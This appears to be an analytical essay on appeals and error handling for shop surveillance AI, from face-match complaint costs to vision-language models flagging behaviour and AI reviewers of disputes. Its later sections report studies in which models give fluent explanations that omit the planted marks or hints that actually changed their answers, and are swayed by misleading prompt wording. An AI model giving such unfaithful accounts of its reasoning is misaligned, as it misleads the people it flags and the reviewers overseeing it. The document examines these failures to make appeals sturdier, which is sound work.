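Suppose a chain has 200 shops with 2,000 visitors a day each, and its software wrongly flags 0.02% of visitors. That makes 80 wrong alerts a day. If review removes 70%, staff act on the other 24. If one in ten of those people complains, the chain gets about 880 complaints a year. At three hours each, they take roughly 2,600 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. At £20 an hour, that costs about £53,000 a year, or £260 per shop.

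The share of people who complain is the least certain figure, and a receipt with a phone number will raise that share. The other assumptions also matter a great deal.

| Change to the example | Complaints a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 1.5 |
| One in three people complains | 2,900 | 5 |
| Two fully independent reviewers | 260 | 0.5 |
| A stricter threshold cuts false alerts to a fifth | 175 | 0.3 |

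The last row uses the effect of raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police software. That change also lowered the hit rate by three points. The fivefold cut is rough because it is based on only a handful of false alerts. Still, an operator worried about the cost of complaints should look at its threshold before it makes complaining harder.

Figures in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* imply that staff in New Zealand's Foodstuffs trial left about one alert per shop unconfirmed every ten days, a quarter of the rate in the example. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* reports that staff approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. At that rate, 200 shops would make about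 120 known wrong approaches a year, and one person could handle the complaints in a day a week. Short local lists and a high threshold probably explain much of the difference.

But the example leaves out people whom the software recognised correctly and who dispute the entry. At the New Zealand rate, 200 shops would have roughly 17,000 confirmed matches a year. If one in 20 led to a dispute, the team would get about 850 more cases, which would take longer to handle. A chain of this size could sensibly start with two trained people and recalculate after three months.

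Keeping the evidence reduces privacy. On the same numbers, if the chain keeps records for 90 days only for alerts that staff act on, it will hold about 2,200 records of wrong alerts at any time. If it keeps records of every alert, it will hold about 7,200.

### Measuring whether it works

The reversal rate is the share of disputes in which the team finds a mistake. A rate near zero may mean that the shops make few mistakes or that the team habitually sides with them. A high rate may mean that the shops are careless or that only the most obviously wronged people dispute their flags. The operator can tell these apart by having the team recheck a random sample of undisputed flags. If the team finds no mistakes among 300, their error rate is probably below 1%. If it finds 15, about one undisputed flag in 20 is wrong and most of the people affected are staying silent.

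The operator should measure time to clear from the confrontation until the last recipient confirms the correction. If it stops counting when it sends the apology, a customer can count as cleared while another shop still has her on its list. The average hides the worst cases, so the operator should publish how long the slowest tenth of cases took.

People the team has cleared should almost never be flagged again. Repeat flags are hard to count, because recognising a cleared person would mean keeping her face. The operator can instead count rejected alerts for each watchlist entry, and ask complainants whether they have an earlier reference number. In the worked example, if all 200 shops search the same 10,000 faces, an average entry causes about three wrong alerts a year. An entry that causes three in a week is producing them at about 50 times the average rate. Foodstuffs reviews its entries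 quarterly for problems such as excessive false positives, but by then such an entry would have caused nearly 40 wrong alerts. The system could suspend an entry automatically after the second rejected alert in a week.

Operators need to count results separately for each ethnic group. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects both the software's accuracy and the way staff respond, since guards may treat two equally doubtful matches differently.

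An operator can spot some warning signs without statistics. According to the FTC, Rite Aid required staff to report bad matches using a button in its later software but did nothing to make sure they did. An operator has a similar problem if guards log fewer approaches than the CCTV shows, if some branches never issue a receipt, or if the team's answers regularly arrive after the evidence has expired. Another sign is repeated apologies for "human error" without any change to training or settings.

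Outsiders will notice things the operator doesn't. The ICO's audits of five police forces that use facial recognition produced 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

The operator should decide before launch which results would make it switch the system off, and who can give the order. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator's audit began. A retailer might commit to a pause if reviewers miss more than half of the planted tests in a month, or if more than one flag in 50 in the random sample is mistaken. The person who can order the system off shouldn't be a manager whose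 bonus depends on reducing theft.

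## What changes when the cameras can interpret behaviour and act

A reviewer can settle many disputed face matches by comparing two photographs, but has no second photograph to compare when a camera flags somebody for what she appears to be doing. Many newer systems that flag behaviour use vision-language models, which take images and a written question or instruction and reply in ordinary text. An operator can ask such a model to describe a clip, find everyone in a red jacket, or report anyone who hides something in a coat.

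### What is on sale

The British frozen-food chain Iceland runs such a system, SAI One, on its shops' CCTV. It looks for missed scans and part-payment at the checkouts, and for customers who hide goods or eat them in the aisles. Staff get an alert on a handheld terminal, with footage and the person's location, within eight seconds of the suspicious activity "being confirmed", according to The Grocer. A customer who disputes an alert should ask who or what confirmed it. The Grocer reports that some 200 stores use the system. Retail Systems' *Iceland reduces retail losses by 80 per cent using computer vision* gives more than 1,000, which seems to be the total number of Iceland shops, given by mistake.

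Iceland is also considering facial recognition, alerts when a past offender returns, and broadcasts to nearby stores. Any of these could make the effects of one misread gesture last longer.

In its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), the Home Office gives examples of how police might use similar tools. They could search hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV for a jacket of a particular colour and style, to trace the route of someone wanted for a violent offence. That route could easily include sightings of someone else in the same jacket. Software on live CCTV at a known suicide spot could alert a police station when somebody repeatedly paces the area. The department calls such tools "inferential". Retail Times' *Antare launches AI physical security platform, transforming unwatched camera footage into intelligence* (2026) describes a British platform that automatically reviews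 recorded video from body-worn and fixed cameras.

Operators can easily change what these systems look for. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested a design in which one model describes a clip and a second program scores how strongly the description implies each label on a list, such as "fighting" or "normal". To look for something new, the operator types in another label. A shop could start flagging loitering one morning, and a customer flagged that afternoon would have had no way of knowing the rule.

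Much of the law covers identification. The EU's coming two-person rule applies to matches, and Britain's stricter limits on automated decisions cover face templates used to identify people. If an alert reports a hidden bottle without identifying anyone, probably neither applies, although general data protection rights still do. The Home Office's planned law would cover "similar technologies" as well as facial recognition, but it is for police and other public bodies.

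### No agreed fact to check

A face match is either correct or incorrect, even if nobody can tell which, but whether someone's behaviour justifies calling the police is a judgement. It is hard to determine how models make that judgement. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared online. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police, and asked each question three times. Human annotators had labelled 39% of the videos as showing a theft or break-in.

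| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Recommended police when the video showed no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Gave different answers to the same police question | 0.8% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
| Variation in police recommendations that the researchers could explain | 37% | 25% | 10% |

The GPT-4 figures exclude the many videos on which the model refused to answer. In one case, a visitor waited at a front door, looking through some papers. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime but then recommended calling the police because of possible mail theft, so the visitor would have had no consistent accusation to rebut.

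The last row of the table covers the type of activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and the neighbourhood. All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police at night. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to do so in whiter neighbourhoods, although they were not given the videos' locations.

Human annotators also disagreed with each other on 40% of the videos. The first two gave different answers to at least one question, such as what the person was doing, and a third broke the tie. If a vendor tests its software against labels like these, "accurate" means that the software agrees with the majority of annotators.

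Models have improved a lot since then. Wyze, which makes home cameras, tested 32 models on 1,118 clips from its customers (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026, *OpenHome*). Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. On questions about a person's or animal's intent, scores ran from 28.9% to 87.2%. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 65.7% on questions about the order of events. In a shop, an accusation may depend on whether the customer put the lipstick back before or after she reached into her bag. A model could give a convincing account of her intent and still get that order wrong.

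The models had little chance to reason before answering and saw only one frame per second, which may have lowered their scores. But some of them, including two of the four best, had helped draft the questions. Wyze also kept only questions that the footage could answer, which excludes the ambiguous gestures that people are most likely to dispute.

Even fights are not easy for models to recognise. The four small models that Benschop and colleagues tested classified 82% to 86% of clips correctly, but falsely reported fights in 8.5% to 24.5% of ordinary clips. Blurring faces to protect privacy raised the rate of false alerts by 2 to 10.5 percentage points.

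### Different answers from the same footage

In the home-camera study, a single model usually gave the same answer when asked again, partly because the researchers had turned down its randomness. But different models disagreed on 30% to 77% of the videos. Some of this disagreement came from vague replies, since "it depends" counted as a separate answer. Still, an operator that switches vendors could change who gets flagged without changing its rules.

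A written account can also be wrong in more ways than a similarity score. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested video systems on 27 published recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported were not fully supported by the recording. The best system attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, so a suspect could be blamed for someone else's threat. These rates may not hold for routine footage, because the recordings lean towards serious incidents, and each system ran only once.

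### Reasons that may not be the real ones

These systems write in sentences, so they can give a reason with every flag. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons reveal what swayed the answer. Small models were asked simple questions, such as the colour of a shape, and then marks pointing to a wrong answer were added to the picture. On 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got right without the marks, it chose the wrong answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation never mentioned the marks.

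Adding a misleading sentence as well raised the errors to 49 out of 50, but only six of those explanations now mentioned neither hint. Most mentioned only the sentence and still left out the marks. Telling the model to give its evidence and disclose any hints didn't reliably help either. Across 12 comparisons of models and tasks, errors rose with that instruction in seven and fell in three.

Such hints may have less effect on larger models. But a shop's system could contain similar ones, such as a warning left over from an earlier alert or a line in the instructions describing the branch as high-risk. A customer who asked why the system had flagged her might get a fluent explanation about her hands and her bag that left out the hint. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a related failure, in which a model focuses on the right part of a picture but still describes it wrongly, favouring a plausible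 explanation over what the picture shows.

A reviewer should therefore treat the written reason as an allegation to check against the footage. The reason isn't evidence of how the software reached its output, and it may not satisfy the EU court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied.

### The accuracy paradox

As the software improves, the people it still gets wrong become harder to believe. Suppose that everyone whom a system wrongly flags complains, and so do 2% of those it rightly flags, because they are lying or think the response was unfair. If p is the precision, the share of complaints that come from wrongly flagged people is

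(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 0.02 × p)

| Precision | Justified complaints per 1,000 flags | Unjustified complaints per 1,000 flags | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 5% |

When 90% of flags are correct, most complaints are justified, but when 99.9% are correct, about 19 in 20 complaints are unjustified. In the second case, a reviewer who has read a few hundred complaints will probably expect the next one to be unjustified too.

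Scoring reviewers by their total number of mistakes can favour those who reject every complaint. Suppose 100,000 flags at 99.9% precision lead to 100 justified complaints and 1,998 unjustified ones. A careful reviewer who decides 95% of each kind correctly makes about 105 mistakes, while one who rejects everything unread makes 100. Operators should measure the share of justified complaints that a reviewer upholds, for instance by mixing in test complaints known to be justified.

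The 2% figure and the assumption that every wronged person complains are both guesses. If only one in ten wronged people complains, the share of complaints that are justified falls to 36% at 90% precision and 0.5% at 99.9%.

Shop staff may go through something similar. Asian Trader's *Iceland reduces retail loss and shrinkage by 80% using AI* reports that almost halving false alerts led more staff to adopt the system, and that they now respond to 90% of its crime alerts. This is a sensible reaction to a better tool, but it also gives staff less practice in questioning the alerts.

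### What a disputed judgement needs

For a face match, the alert record should include two pictures and a score, among other things. For a behaviour flag, the operator should keep the clip, the exact frames given to the model, the full instructions with any earlier warnings, and the model's version and settings. The exact frames matter because a reviewer who watches the whole video may see a movement that fell between two of them. Mustafa and Husain add that the person must know that software generated the claim, which stretch of footage it relies on, and how often the system errs in those conditions.

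With that file, a reviewer can run the model again, say 20 times. If it flags the customer in 11 runs, the original flag was close to a coin toss. If it flags her every time, the output is stable but may still be wrong. The reviewer can also delete the earlier warning or the high-risk label and see whether the model still flags her, which may expose an influence missing from the stated reason. The vendor has to keep the old model available for as long as people can complain, and the operator needs to put that in the contract, especially if the model runs on a third company's servers.

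The operator should also write down in advance which behaviours it flags, and date each change. Anyone can check a flag for "put an unpaid item in a bag" against the footage, but not one for "behaved suspiciously". The EU court's ban on self-learning criteria in passenger screening serves a similar purpose. The model may not follow the written rule, however. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports that vision-language models, unlike people, don't follow the rules they state for themselves. The operator therefore needs to test the system on near misses, such as a customer who pockets her own phone.

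Designers also choose how readily a system flags people as suspicious. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that models tended to interpret behaviour as innocent and missed crimes, so they added a final step with a "criminal bias". On low-resolution footage this raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by 11.8 percentage points. A vendor may find that acceptable, but a customer has good reason to ask whether the shop's system has such a step and how many more innocent people it flags.

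A camera can't show what a flagged person meant to do, but she can explain it. Before the operator ejects her, adds her face to a list, warns other stores or calls the police, a member of staff should watch the clip and listen to her. How much the system may do by itself should depend on how badly a mistake would harm her, whatever confidence score the software gives. If a camera flags someone at a known suicide spot, staff can go to them at once, because a delay could be fatal and talking to them is already a way of hearing them. An immediate threat with a weapon may also justify acting before this review.

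The best check on a flag is evidence that doesn't depend on the video, such as the till record or the contents of the bag. Another video model is a weaker check, because it may fail on the same recordings. In the body-camera test, all four systems that used sound did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise.

### AI as the reviewer of appeals

An AI reviewer could examine the clip for every complaint, even if many were unjustified. Mustafa and Husain's test gives some idea of how well this might work. They used another company's model to judge whether the recordings supported the events the systems had reported, and compared it with two human annotators on 100 events. Its verdicts matched theirs on 96. It accepted one of the 25 unsupported events and rejected three of the 75 supported ones. With only 25 unsupported events, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be as high as one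 in five.

Suppose such an AI reviewer sorts the 2,098 complaints from the earlier example and misjudges 4% of the justified complaints and 4% of the unjustified ones. It picks out 96 of the 100 justified complaints and about 80 of the others. This largely undoes the accuracy paradox, because a human who reviews those 176 cases finds that more than half are justified and has no reason to assume that complainants lie.

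The other 1,922 complaints include four justified ones, or 20 if the software misses one in five. Staff will hardly look at a complaint if they know the software has put it in that group. The software could therefore move a complaint up the queue, or clear somebody when little is at stake, but only a person who doesn't know its verdict should reject a complaint.

The wording of the question also affects an AI reviewer's answer. In one test in *Beyond What They Say*, the instructions attributed a wrong answer to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still chose it in 43 of 49 scenes. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that two older models agreed with absurd statements about pictures 75% and 78% of the time. An AI reviewer should therefore not see the original verdict, and it should be asked "What does the customer do with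 her hands in this clip?" rather than "Did she steal the lipstick?" The model should also come from a different company than the system that raised the flag, because that company has less interest in defending it.

### Whether better systems need fewer appeals

As with face matching, spending on better software may do more good than spending on appeals. Going from 90% to 99.9% precision spares 99 of every 100 people who would have been wrongly flagged. Progress has been quick. In early 2025 the best model scored 54% on *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of what social norms call for in everyday videos, while people scored 92%. In the Wyze test, GPT-4o correctly answered 55% of the questions about how a homeowner should respond, and Gemini 4 Argon answered 89.5%. A more capable system could also look for innocent explanations, for instance in the till records, before it alerts anyone.

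This argument holds where a quick check settles the matter and a mistake does little harm. If the software reports a missed scan, an assistant can rescan the basket in a minute, and if the software is nearly always right, there are few wrong flags to appeal. The argument is much weaker when the flag depends on what somebody intended, or when the consequences last, as they would if Iceland's planned broadcasts sent a warning to other shops.

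Better software may also lead to far more flags. If precision rises from 99% to 99.9% but shops send 20 times as many alerts, twice as many people are wrongly flagged. On the assumptions in the table, they would then complain to reviewers who see one justified complaint in 20, down from one in three.
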